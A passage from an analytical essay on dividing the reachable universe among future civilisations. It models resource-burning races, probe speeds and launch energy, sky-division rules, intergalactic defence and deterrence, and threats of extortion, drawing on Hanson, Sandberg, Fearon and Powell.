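This result assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonies differ in their aims and act independently, and that settlement has gone on for many generations. Hanson's later, less technical version in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* also assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light-years in one trip. He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that all these assumptions will hold for at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now.

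Neither version estimates how much of the commons would burn. The 1998 model was meant partly to explain why astronomers see so much unused matter and starlight, so it leaves more unburned than the title suggests. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists in a hurry take whatever supports quick growth and have no use for a star's next few billion years of light. In the later version, a few colonists may stay behind at some oases and eventually fill the whole region. B could therefore lose nearly everything even if the race burned very little, because the racers' descendants would own what was left.

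### A small model of the waste

A participant in a 2026 online discussion of Hanson's argument proposed a simple contest to show how the waste could arise. Two parties, here B and C, each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns an amount *c* of what it owns and wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to its effort. B's payoff is

(0.5 − *c*<sub>B</sub>) + *c*<sub>B</sub> / (*c*<sub>B</sub> + *c*<sub>C</sub>)

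If B burns a little more, it loses that amount, and its share of the second galaxy rises at a rate of *c*<sub>C</sub> / (*c*<sub>B</sub> + *c*<sub>C</sub>)². If both burn the same amount *c*, that rate is 1/(4*c*). B stops burning more when the rate falls to 1, at *c* = 0.25, and C does the same. Each burns half of what it had, gets half of the second galaxy, and ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed on an even split at the start, each would have 1.0.

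The contest assumes that twice the effort brings twice the claim. Raising each effort to a power *r* before working out the shares relaxes this assumption. The higher *r* is, the more a small lead in effort increases a party's share, and when *r* is low, extra effort hardly matters. Each party then burns *r*/4 of the contested resources.

| *r* | Burned by each party | Part of its half-galaxy | What each ends up with |
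|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.5 per cent | 0.9975 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 5 per cent | 0.975 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 50 per cent | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | all of it | 0.5 |

People who expect a race to ruin the universe and people who expect it to do almost no damage can both accept this model, since their disagreement is about *r*.

C's bargaining power also depends on *r*. Suppose C cares only about the new galaxy and will burn its whole half-galaxy to get it. If *r* is 1, B's best reply is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which leaves C with 71 per cent of the new galaxy and B with 0.59 of a galaxy in total. C would then reject an even split of the new galaxy, though it might accept a larger share of it and let B have the old one. If *r* is 0.01, burning everything gets C only 51 per cent of the new galaxy, so it has little to bargain with.

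### What extra energy buys

One use of extra energy is to fly faster, but the gains shrink quickly near the speed of light.

| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Kinetic energy compared with 0.99 | Years behind light after a million light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 10,100 |
| 0.999 | 3.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.99999 | 37 | 10 |

Going from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed takes about 3.5 times the kinetic energy and saves about 9,100 years over a million light-years. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 roughly triples the energy again and saves 900 years. Ships that carry their own fuel for braking need more energy, because the fuel has to be accelerated too. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) gives a rocket equation for a perfect engine. By that equation, going from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed raises the mass at launch from 14 to 45 times the payload, and the total energy rises about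 elevenfold.

*r* can be large even with shrinking gains, since arriving a day early may be enough to win a whole galaxy. In the simplest race that Sandberg considers, the richer of two groups sends a slightly faster probe to every target the poorer group has chosen, and takes them all. A tiny advantage in resources is enough to do this, so *r* is enormous.

Physical limits and luck both weaken this effect. Gas between the stars hits a fast probe like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would heat up to the melting point of iron at about 0.997 of light speed, while a long thin probe could reach about 0.99995. Once both sides fly as fast as their probes can survive, more energy per probe helps neither. The last column of the table is also the most time that any further increase in speed could save. At 0.99999 of light speed, a ship reaches a target a million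 light-years away ten years after light would, so leaving eleven years earlier saves more time than unlimited energy would. If bad luck, such as a breakdown or a poor landing site, can easily delay a ship by a decade, more speed rarely changes who is first.

Launching the probes would also take little energy compared with a star's output. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates what it would take to send probes from the Solar System to every galaxy within range. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can copy itself from local materials, and a rocket to slow it down. The calculation assumes that collectors around the Sun capture a third of its output and that the launchers waste half of the energy they receive.

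| Braking rocket | Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Bright galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Time needed with the collectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5 | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8 | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99 | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

Even with a 500-tonne replicator, the slowest of these programmes would need about 11,000 years of sunlight, and the Sun has billions of years left.

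A faster version would need far more probes and energy because of dust. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that at 0.99 of light speed, about 31 unshielded probes must set out for each one that reaches the most distant galaxies, and they round this up to 40. At 0.999, smaller grains could destroy a probe, so by the same dust model it would meet nearly three times as many dangerous grains. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the number of such grains, so well over 10,000 would have to leave for each of those galaxies. Including the heavier rockets, the whole programme would use roughly as much energy as the Sun emits in three years, which is less than a billionth of what it has left. At slightly higher speeds, the number of probes would rise so steeply that dust acts much like a speed limit, unless someone invents better shields.

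### The case for large waste

A researcher in the 2026 discussion had once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlers would squander most of the galaxy's resources, but after spending some time on the question lowered that probability to about 30 per cent. Hanson's papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. For example, settlers might use up most of the starlight emitted during the race but leave the stars themselves alone. The Sun radiates only about one fifteen-millionth of its mass-energy in a million years, and nobody knows how to release the rest quickly.

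The researcher also doubted that selection would have time to work. Settlers can probably reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, but evolution needs many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg similarly expect two or three stages to be enough for every reachable star. There is less reason for this doubt when settlers travel between galaxies, particularly in slow ships. According to Sandberg, ships travelling at half the speed of light can get 86 per cent further if they stop every billion years to accelerate again, because cosmic expansion gradually slows a coasting ship. Faster ships gain less from stopping, so a race between them would have fewer generations.

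The toy contest was meant to model a different use of the energy, in which parties build more ships, including warships, and fight for each system as they reach it. Speed has a physical limit, but parties can keep adding ships until they run out of raw material. If twice as many ships win about twice as many systems, *r* is close to 1. Parties that start in one solar system can burn only that system, which is negligible compared with billions of galaxies. The loss becomes large only if colonies burn the galaxies they have just won in order to reach the next ones. That could happen if no ship can compete over very long distances, so that every colony has fresh targets within range, and if colonies can turn stars into energy quickly, perhaps by feeding them to small black holes.

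The sceptical researcher accepted that battles over new systems might lead to a lot of waste after all, and thought there were no strong arguments either way. On speed alone, the low estimates of *r* look right to within a wide margin. Nobody has made a similar calculation for fleets, and the result would depend on how easily a newly landed colony can defend itself.

An agreement is worth having even if *r* is tiny. In the contest, a party that makes a very small effort would then get almost half of the second galaxy, but a party that makes no effort would still get nothing. The contest also assumes that everyone starts at the same time. A low *r* means money can't make up for a late start, so the parties would compete over their departure dates.

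### Why an early launch is hard to undo

Launching early would take little of the Sun's energy. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a minimum of less than a minute of that output for 10 billion one-kilogram probes at 0.99 of light speed, counting only their kinetic energy. C wouldn't need to control the Sun, because a thousandth of its output would be enough to launch the whole antimatter programme in just over three months. Launching the 40 probes for a single galaxy would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in five months.

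Whether B can catch up depends on how fast C's ships are. Sandberg gives a simple condition. If C leaves at speed *v*₁ and B leaves *d* years later at a higher speed *v*₂, B reaches a target at distance *L* first if

*L*/*v*₁ − *L*/*v*₂ > *d*

with distances in light-years and speeds as fractions of light speed. If C leaves at 0.5 and B follows ten years later at 0.99, B overtakes it after about 10 light-years. If C leaves at 0.99 and B follows a year later at 0.999, B overtakes it after about 110 light-years and still reaches every other galaxy first. But if C is already flying as fast as any probe can survive, B never catches up.

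Leaving early is therefore unlikely to succeed while ships are still improving. Hanson makes the same point about coordination in general. While the home system is growing and innovating rapidly, richer and more advanced expeditions can overrun anyone who left without permission, but only until progress slows. Sandberg adds that a weaker group has a special reason to leave early and in secret, since it would lose an open race between mature technologies.

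Reaching a galaxy slightly earlier may not be enough to keep it. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that machines starting with one square kilometre of solar panels could take Mercury apart and build collectors around the Sun in 31 years. If C landed a week before B, it would have almost nothing to keep B out with, whereas with a fifty-year lead it could have the full power of a star at its first landing site.

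### What an early launch does to each rule

If galaxies are allocated in advance, each party knows which are its own and has no reason to hurry to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that clear rules would also make other countries more likely to stop a grab while they still could. But if C's probes reach B's galaxies decades before B's do, C will control them despite B's legal title.

An auction lets the parties express how much they want particular galaxies, and it can raise money for those who want none. It works well for selling A's surplus. B and C don't mind which galaxies they get, so an auction between them would mostly turn present wealth into permanent territory, a danger Forethought also points out. Secret launches undermine the auction because C gets galaxies without paying, and other bidders who suspect this offer less.

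A lottery avoids arguments over which galaxies are better. A single draw for everything would be reckless, because the loser would have nothing to lose by launching. Separate draws for each galaxy group are much safer. If B had an even chance at each of a million groups, its share would almost certainly fall between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent. C could still launch before the draw and reach groups it might otherwise lose.

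The parties could also hold some galaxies in common for newcomers or for correcting mistakes, somewhat as the Antarctic Treaty sets aside disputed claims. These galaxies would be the easiest to seize, because no party would have ships on the way to them. If the parties reserved a tenth of the reachable galaxies, whoever launched early could take 2 billion of them without meeting a competitor.

Limits on speed or on the number of launches deal directly with a high *r*. A launch limit could stop B and C from turning galaxies into fleets, but it would do little to stop theft, since one successful replicator can fill a galaxy with copies. A speed limit reduces the territory everyone can reach. In Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, ships at 0.8 of light speed reach fewer than a fifth as many galaxies as ships at 0.99, though they could recover some of the loss by stopping and accelerating again.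 A speed limit also strongly rewards cheating. If everyone else kept to 0.99 and C flew at 0.999, C would reach Andromeda about 23,000 years before them.

Delaying departure gives the parties time to think and loses them almost no galaxies, but it also gives each of them more time to cheat. The danger is greatest close to home. C could hide a 30-gram seed at a star 100 light-years away and might control that star's entire output a few centuries later. If everyone else waited a million years, C could use this hidden base to launch missions to all the unclaimed resources. The parties would therefore need to guard every nearby star throughout a long delay.

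All six rules fail in the same way if C leaves early and nobody responds, so a workable rule must make the response fast. While all the parties are in one solar system, light from a large launch reaches the others within hours. If B keeps its own probes loaded and aimed at C's share, it can send them as soon as it sees C cheat. C's lead is then hours or days, far too short to fortify anything. However, a false alarm could start the race this arrangement is meant to prevent. Programming the probes to hand over wrongly claimed territory on arrival would reduce that risk, if the parties could trust those instructions.

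### A rule for A, B and C

A keeps the Local Group and sells its other titles equally to B and C, so those two need to divide everything else in half. The simplest way is to divide the sky with a plane through the Milky Way, so that B takes every galaxy group on one side and C takes every group on the other. One of them can choose the plane and the other can then pick a side, so whoever chooses the plane gains nothing by making the division unfair.

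Dividing by direction makes cheating easier to see. Any C ship that heads into B's half of the sky breaks the rule, and B doesn't need to know which galaxy it is aimed at. Dividing this way also gives each party an advantage in its own half. If both leave on the same day at the same speed, B's ships can fly straight to B's galaxies. C could land on its own side and launch across the border from there, but that route is longer, so B would arrive first.

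Giving C the outermost galaxies would let it expand for longer before running out of room, but C would then bear all the losses from delay. The most distant galaxies slip out of reach first, and roughly four are lost for every year the parties wait. C, the party most eager to expand, would therefore have the strongest reason to leave early. If the parties divide the sky instead, B and C share the loss evenly, and C can still expand to the edge of the reachable universe. The border is also smaller, since a sphere that divides the reachable volume in half has about two and a half times the area of a flat plane through the middle.

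If weaker dark energy brings more galaxies within reach, they already belong to one side or the other, so nobody has to negotiate. Losses to another civilisation would still fall mainly on one party, as they would with any list. Dividing the sky into several alternating sectors would spread that risk more evenly but create more borders. Two halves seem better, with a promise made in advance to share large losses by using territory that is still empty as compensation.

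The parties should finish this division while ships are still improving, because a party that leaves early will probably be overtaken by faster ships. They should agree to leave together once waiting for a better ship would take more years than it would save. After that, delay mainly helps whoever is willing to cheat. The parties don't need to settle all their philosophical questions first. Forethought suggests that spacecraft could build radio telescopes on arrival and listen for further instructions, so B could claim its galaxies now and decide later which lives to create there. B would have to send those instructions before cosmic expansion makes the galaxies unreachable.

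A should leave before the others. A secret launch that takes a few dozen galaxies would hardly affect B, which has about 10 billion, but it could take most of the Local Group from A. With everyone's consent, A could send probes to the rest of the Milky Way, Andromeda and the smaller galaxies around them a century before the general departure. B and C would lose nothing they had been promised. The Milky Way's dust may make it impractical to launch at distant galaxies directly from the Sun, so Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a few staging points several thousand light-years outside the galaxy. Those would lie inside A's territory, so A should grant B and C the right to use them for a fixed period that ends once the last ships have gone.

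## Working out whether attack would pay

Landing first gives B its galaxies, but B keeps them only while C sees no profit in taking them. C might hold back because its attack would probably fail. That is peace through defence. Or C might expect to win, and hold back because B would then do it more harm than the prize was worth. That is deterrence, and it is mutual if every party expects an attack to cost it more than it gains. In symbols, attack pays when

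*pV* > *K* + *sL*

where *V* is the value of the territory to the attacker, *p* the chance of taking it, *K* the cost of trying, *s* the chance of punishment and *L* the loss that punishment would bring. Defence lowers *p* and raises *K*, while deterrence raises *s* and *L*. Distance usually helps defence and weakens deterrence, so a settlement that relies on one where only the other works will fail.

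### Lasers between galaxies

AI researcher Beren Millidge set out a detailed case for defence in November 2025, and Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, retold it in 2026. They imagine a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda. Each galaxy belongs to one civilisation that can use all the galaxy's energy and has nothing useful left to invent. Known physics holds, so nothing travels faster than light. The attacker can choose between lasers, projectiles and invasion fleets.

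Lasers seem impossible to defend against. If collectors around some 260 million stars like the Sun fired together, they could put 10³⁵ watts on one target, which would have no warning because no signal could arrive before the light. Overcoming the Earth's gravity to blow it apart takes about 10³² joules, which the beams could deliver in about a millisecond. Wiblin's figure of a few microseconds is a mistake.

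A more serious question is whether the beam would still be narrow when it arrived. Light spreads as it leaves a mirror, an effect called diffraction, and the radius of the spot it makes is roughly

*s* = 1.22 *λd* / *D*

where *λ* is the wavelength, *d* the distance and *D* the width of the mirror. The table uses infrared light with a wavelength of a millionth of a metre, and a distance of 2.5 million light-years. The last column assumes that the planet absorbs all the light that hits it.

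| Width of mirror | Radius of spot | Time to deliver 10³² joules to an Earth-sized planet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 29 billion km | about 650 years |
| 1,000 km | 29 million km | about 6 hours |
| 10,000 km | 2.9 million km | about 3 minutes |
| 4.5 million km | 6,400 km | 1 millisecond |
| 100 million km | 290 km | 1 millisecond |

Two critiques get this calculation wrong and make the laser look less practical than it is. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) concludes that beams fail between galaxies because light from a one-kilometre mirror would spread over about 3 light-years, but its own formula gives a spot a thousand times smaller. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge, says a target a few hundred kilometres wide would need a mirror of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, when about 10¹¹ metres would be enough.

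That is still 100 million kilometres, far more than the thousand or so that the critique attributes to Millidge. But an attacker would need mirrors about that wide anyway to keep them from melting. If each star had its own mirror 1,000 kilometres wide, the mirror would have to reflect nearly 500 trillion watts per square metre. A mirror 100 million kilometres wide would face less than 40 times the intensity of sunlight on Earth. A shell of collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be 300 million kilometres across, so whoever had built one could probably build the mirror too.

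A galaxy's lasers don't have to work as one instrument, which answers the critique's further objection that signals can't cross the galaxy fast enough to make them do so. Only the parts of each star's own mirror must stay synchronized, since beams from different stars add up at the target. The lasers' operators can set the firing time in advance.

The attacker's main difficulty is aiming. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Wiblin thinks the positions of stars are predictable enough over those 5 million years, so anything built around a star is exposed. But a habitat (an artificial world that houses people or computers) can move in the meantime.

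How far a habitat has to move depends on the power of the beam. If it changes its speed by one metre per second, after 5 million years it could be anywhere within about 1,000 times the Earth-Sun distance of where it would otherwise have been. An attacker could spread 10³⁵ watts over that circle and still deliver some 900 times the intensity of sunlight on Earth, which would kill everyone inside the habitat. If the habitat changes its speed by 100 metres per second, the circle grows to 1.7 light-years in radius and the beam delivers only a tenth of the intensity of sunlight. Wiblin is therefore too optimistic in suggesting that moving "even a little" is enough, but a civilisation that can take stars apart could easily make a change of 100 metres per second every few million years.

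Millidge recommends that defenders take stars apart and share the hydrogen among billions of habitats on irregular orbits, each with fuel for billions of years. The anonymous critique notes that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as crowded ones, so they can't hide. But that heat shows only where a habitat was when it gave it off. The critique's objection to Millidge's idea of sheltering behind a giant black hole is stronger, because the hole's gravity bends passing light and can concentrate it on whatever is behind.

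Some giant black holes also shoot out narrow jets of matter and energy, which could in principle serve as weapons. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* calculates that a jet one degree wide, aimed at the Milky Way from Andromeda, would be over 40,000 light-years across when it arrived. If it were as powerful as one of the strongest known jets, it would deliver less than a ten-millionth of the intensity of sunlight. Turning the jet towards a new target would take millions of years.

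### Projectiles and invasion fleets

A projectile can survey the target galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of its flight, choose a habitat and steer into it. It needs no explosive, because at 90% of light speed each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT.

A projectile also arrives after the light from its launch, so defenders who see the launch have time to prepare. If it comes from Andromeda, they have about 280,000 years at 0.9 of light speed, 25,000 years at 0.99, and only 250 years at 0.9999. They have less time if they miss the launch. A sensor 1,000 light-years out gives 111 years' warning at 0.9 of light speed and 10 years at 0.99. If nobody notices the projectile until it is a light-hour away, they have less than seven minutes even at 0.9. The anonymous critique gives 4,000 seconds of warning in this last case, but that is the flight time, and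 the light that reveals the projectile takes 3,600 of those seconds to arrive.

The defenders only have to make the projectile miss. They can burn material off one side with a laser, which pushes it off course, or blind its sensors so that it can't steer back. According to the critique, this is no gentle nudge, since pushing a million-tonne projectile sideways at 25 metres per second takes about 10²⁰ joules. But launching it at 0.9 of light speed takes about 10²⁶ joules. With seven minutes' warning instead of an hour, the push would have to be ten times as hard, and the defenders would still use only about a hundred-thousandth of the energy the attacker did.

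The attacker's best reply is to split each projectile into a cloud of smaller ones, mixed with decoys, all dodging at random. The defence might then run out of lasers or tracking capacity long before it ran out of energy. Wiblin therefore wants plenty of spare sensors and lasers, along with belts of dust outside the galaxy that would damage projectiles and make them glow.

Invasion fleets do worst in this analysis because they have to stop. A ship that brakes with a rocket must carry its braking fuel the whole way, and its exhaust points at the defenders for thousands of years, making it visible. If it survives, it faces a galaxy's industry with its own supplies millions of light-years behind it. According to the critique, ships could brake without fuel, using magnetic sails that drag against the thin gas between galaxies, or sails pushed by light. Such a fleet would need fewer resources,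 but the critique acknowledges that the sails would be visible too.

Small invaders are harder to dismiss. Armstrong and Sandberg's replicator weighs 30 grams, and one that landed unnoticed could build an enemy base inside the galaxy, within a few light-years of its targets instead of millions. Wiblin treats this as the attacker's ideal and admits that the defence would have to work almost perfectly, even under bombardment. This is the weakest step in the argument, because he doesn't estimate how small an object the defensive network could detect.

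### When the advantage disappears

Millidge and Wiblin conclude that in a war between mature galaxies, the attacker would lose more than it could gain. Wiblin gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips, which would end up with more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading the next one. That reasoning applies quite well to B, since B could fill any galaxy it uses for war with happy lives instead.

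The energy needed for a war would do little to deter C once C has filled its territory, because C would then have no better use for that energy than trying to expand. If C values holding a galaxy even after burning most of its stars, a campaign that uses a thousand galaxies' worth of energy and wins one is still a gain. Only a very small chance of success, or the danger of losing territory itself, would deter C. B should therefore ask whether its defences would hold, rather than assume that C would be unwilling to use the energy.

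An attacker might also want destruction for its own sake. In the 2023 interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg describes a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering. It would want to take resources from any neighbour whose way of life involved pain, even if its people were happy on average. Wiblin, the interviewer, thinks such an attacker could usually get what it wanted using fewer resources by bargaining. That seems plausible if the attacker objects to one practice, but much less plausible if it objects to the neighbour's existence.

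Dispersal also sacrifices efficiency. The most efficient structures may be large and slow, which makes them easy targets, and minds that need fast communication between their parts work best when those parts are close together. If B gave up 10 per cent of its output to live in moving habitats, it would lose the equivalent of a billion of its 10 billion galaxies even if no attack ever came. Nobody has worked out the real figure.

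The argument also assumes two equal and fully prepared sides. The anonymous critique calls this circular. That goes too far, because the attacker might have had the advantage even between equals. But a much richer attacker could tolerate a great deal of waste, and a newly landed colony has no sensor network and may have all its industry on one planet. Wiblin makes the same point about humanity today. New discoveries could also overturn the conclusion. Millidge's weapons are all extensions of things people in the 2020s already understand, and a civilisation millions of years older might have others.

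### Inside a single galaxy

Sandberg expects war to be unlikely on the largest scales, because everything is moving apart, but he thinks several hostile parties would find it hard to share a single solar system. The figures below, which ignore cosmic expansion, show how quickly the defender's advantages shrink with distance.

| Distance | Age of aiming information on impact | How far a habitat drifts after a change of 100 m/s | Mirror needed for an Earth-sized spot | Warning of a projectile at 0.99 of light speed |
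|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years (nearest star) | 8.4 years | 27 million km | 8 km | 15 days |
| 100,000 light-years (across the Milky Way) | 200,000 years | 0.07 light-years | 180,000 km | 1,000 years |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 1.7 light-years | 4.5 million km | 25,000 years |
| 50 million light-years (Virgo cluster) | 100 million years | 33 light-years | 90 million km | 500,000 years |

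Between neighbouring stars, dodging hardly works. An attacker using the light of one Sun could cover the whole circle in which the habitat might be and still deliver over 100 times the intensity of sunlight on Earth. To reduce that to ordinary sunlight, the habitat would have to change its speed by about a kilometre per second every eight years. That is roughly six million times as much manoeuvring per year as it needs against an attacker in Andromeda.

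At still shorter range, attackers may have the advantage. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that space lacks much of what has traditionally helped defenders on Earth, such as hiding places, fortified positions and nearby supplies, so whoever seizes the initiative tends to keep it and the best defence is an immediate counterattack. Kleitz is writing about wars that today's states might fight in space, and thinks deterrence and arms control could still prevent them. Branwen (2009), in *Colder wars*, is more pessimistic, arguing that an asteroid sent at a planet could arrive from any direction, destroy the victim's ability to strike back and leave nobody sure who had sent it.

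The parties will begin in this position, all in one solar system. Defence will protect them well only after they have spread out, and a border within a galaxy may never become as safe as one between galaxies. This is another reason to give each party whole galaxy groups.

### Punishment that arrives five million years late

Deterrence might work between planets, because B could answer an attack within hours or months. Between galaxies, even certain punishment may come too late to matter. If C, whose home is in the Milky Way, attacks B's base in Andromeda, B's other forces there learn of it quickly, but their reply takes at least 2.5 million years to reach C's home. If C's forces had to travel from the Milky Way to attack, the reply arrives at least 5 million years after C decided to attack. The delay is also at least 5 million years if C seizes something in the Milky Way and B has to see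 it from Andromeda before replying.

Suppose that in this second case C values everything a millionth less for each year it has to wait. A punishment 5 million years away then counts for only e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent, of what it would count for today, so it must be about 150 times as large as the gain to outweigh it. Even if B could destroy everything C owned when the punishment arrived, the threat would deter only grabs that added less than about 0.7 per cent to C's holdings. If C held 10 billion galaxies, the threat would not deter it from taking more than about 70 million others, if it were able to.

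| Distance between the parties | Delay before punishment | Punishment needed if C discounts by a millionth a year | If C discounts by a billionth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 light-years | 200,000 years | 1.2 times the gain | 1.0002 times |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | about 150 times | 1.005 times |
| 50 million light-years | 100 million years | about 10⁴³ times | 1.1 times |

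A very patient C could therefore be deterred across great distances. But C might have good reasons to discount the future, such as the chance that B will no longer exist or that B's descendants won't care about an ancient theft. Those descendants would gain little by punishing it. The kind of habitat that protects B from C's lasers would also protect C from B's. Wiblin recommends a hidden second-strike force, but where defence is strong, that force can't do much harm to an aggressor who has also prepared.

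B could shorten the delay by keeping weapons near C's galaxies, but these would be just as useful for a surprise attack. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), political scientist James Fearon illustrates this danger with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated meetings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the one who shot him.

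Fearon shows that no division is stable if the advantage of striking first is large enough compared with the losses from war. Suppose B and C each have a 60 per cent chance of winning if they strike first and a 40 per cent chance if they are attacked, and that each would lose 5 per cent of everything at stake in the fighting, whoever wins. Each then expects 55 per cent from striking first and will accept no less in peace, but there isn't enough to give both of them 55 per cent. If each would lose 15 per cent instead, both will accept 45 per cent and an even split works. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause a war on their own. He thinks they more often reduce the range of divisions both sides would accept when there is already another obstacle to agreement.

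Misjudged strength is one of those other things. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side even odds. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by revealing its plans, because that would have made the plans less likely to work. B would have the same trouble with a hidden second-strike force. The weapons can't deter C unless C believes they exist, but once B shows C where they are, C can destroy them.

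### Why the weaker party may attack

Fearon's broader puzzle is why wars happen at all, since war destroys things and some division would always leave both sides better off than fighting. Part of his answer is that a party growing stronger can't commit to keeping such a division later. So the declining party may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

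B is in that position if C's economy grows faster. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) models when B would fight. Suppose the total income from all resources is 1 in every period, and B values income in each period at 0.9 times the same income one period earlier. If B attacks now, it has an even chance of winning everything for good, but the war permanently destroys a tenth of the income. Attacking is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 a period to B, or 4.5 in total after discounting.

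If B waits, its chance of winning falls to one in six. C could then expect 5/6 × 0.9 = 0.75 per period from a war, so it will demand that much in peace and leave B with 0.25. C can offer B at most all of this period's income now. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.25 to B, which is less than B expects from attacking now, so B attacks.

Both sides lose by this, because a permanent even split would be worth 5 to each and war is worth only 4.5. C would gladly promise an even split, but B knows that C will be able to break the promise in the next period. Making the war more destructive solves the problem.

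| Part of income that war destroys | B's payoff from attacking now | B's best payoff from peace | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.25 | attacks |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | is indifferent |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 5.5 | keeps the peace |

Destruction discourages B from attacking because it makes the attack worth less and lowers what C can later demand by threatening a war of its own. Patience made retaliation more effective, but in this model it makes peace harder to keep, because the more patient B is, the less C's one generous payment matters to it. If B hardly discounts the future at all, war has to destroy a quarter of the income, rather than a fifth, before B prefers peace.

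The speed of a shift in power also matters. Powell's general condition for war is that one side's power grows by more in a single period than the two sides save by not fighting. If B's chance of winning fell from one half to one sixth over ten equal steps, each step would be worth about 0.03 of the income, while peace saves 0.1. C could then keep buying peace one period at a time. Small yearly transfers from C to B would work even better, because they would prevent a gap in power from opening. Fearon finds a precedent in the European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, to give them less reason to attack it.

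A concession can itself shift the balance. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more, and the Winter War followed. The launch sites that A is to lend B and C just outside the Milky Way pose the same risk. If either stayed after its last ship had left, it would have a base within a few thousand light-years of A's worlds, so A should not let either of them build anything there that could outlast the lease.

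Powell describes another path to war that requires no decline. Armed peace costs money every year, and a party that destroys its rival can stop paying. Suppose B and C are equally strong and each spends 15 per cent of its income on defence. If a war would destroy 10 per cent of everything and leave the winner with no one to fear, each would get 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 a period from armed peace and an expected 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 from war. The temptation to attack weakens as defending a galaxy gets cheaper, so even effective defence would not be a secure basis for peace if it cost a third of a party's income.

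War may benefit a party's leaders even if it leaves the party as a whole worse off. In another of Powell's models, the ruling faction chooses war because victory would help it stay in power. If B's government expected to fall in peacetime but survive if it won a war, it might reject an offer that was fair to B as a whole.

### Threats that need no invasion

Strong defences and an even balance of power would still leave B open to extortion, since C can carry out its threats in its own territory. A message travels at light speed and takes almost no resources to send.

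Forethought distinguishes extortion from trade by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the other side had never existed. Trade leaves both sides better off by their own standards. In Forethought's example of extortion, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, the world is worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed.

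Forethought argues that threats that take up only a small part of all resources could destroy most of the value of the future if anyone carried them out. Suppose B thinks that one galaxy filled with suffering is as bad as ten galaxies of happy lives are good. If C threatens to fill 100 million of its galaxies, or 1 per cent of what it has, with suffering, B faces a loss equal to a billion happy galaxies. B would seem to gain by handing over 900 million to prevent this. If the ratio were a hundred to one, the same 1 per cent would cancel out everything B had built.

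C is also unusually well placed to make such threats. B would lose 1 per cent of its happy lives by carrying one out, but C cares about holding territory and would still hold every galaxy it used, so its threats are easy to believe.

B could refuse on principle to give in to threats. If C were certain of that, it would have no reason to make threats for profit, whereas giving in once would invite more demands. But C might doubt B's resolve, or carry out one threat to make the next more convincing. The policy would then be very bad for B. The researcher Tobias Baumann proposed in 2018 that a party could instead adopt a surrogate goal. B would make itself care as much about preventing something harmless, such as the making of a certain useless object, as it does about preventing suffering. C could then threaten to make the objects, and nobody would suffer if it did. This works only if C believes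 that B really has the new goal, and if C has no reason to prefer the old threat.

Defence dominance makes the problem worse. Parrack points out that if attack rarely succeeds, a civilisation that practises eternal torture is as safe as any other, and a just war against it would fail. Distance eventually helps, because once expansion has isolated the two parties, C can no longer receive a payment or learn that B has refused. Until then, the parties have to rule out such threats by controlling what C's colonies can do, and they would have to arrange that before C's ships leave. Forethought thinks it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if this takes a lot of resources.

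### How safe each party would be

A is the hardest to defend. It wants ordinary human life near Earth, which means living on planets with predictable orbits. It can't scatter its people among billions of habitats that move to avoid attack without giving up much of what it wants. It can keep backups and hidden forces in moving habitats, and station sensors and lasers far outside the Milky Way. Its best protection is that B and C have little to gain from attacking it. The Local Group would add almost nothing to their holdings, and no other party is inside it, so A's nearest neighbours are millions of light-years away. That would not protect A from an enemy that hated its way of life, or from one that wanted to extort something from B by threatening people B cared about.

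B and C can rely mainly on defence once they have spread through their galaxies, provided each builds sensors and lasers before much else. Their border is probably safest where it runs through the widest gaps between galaxy groups. B should still expect C to test the border once C's half is full.

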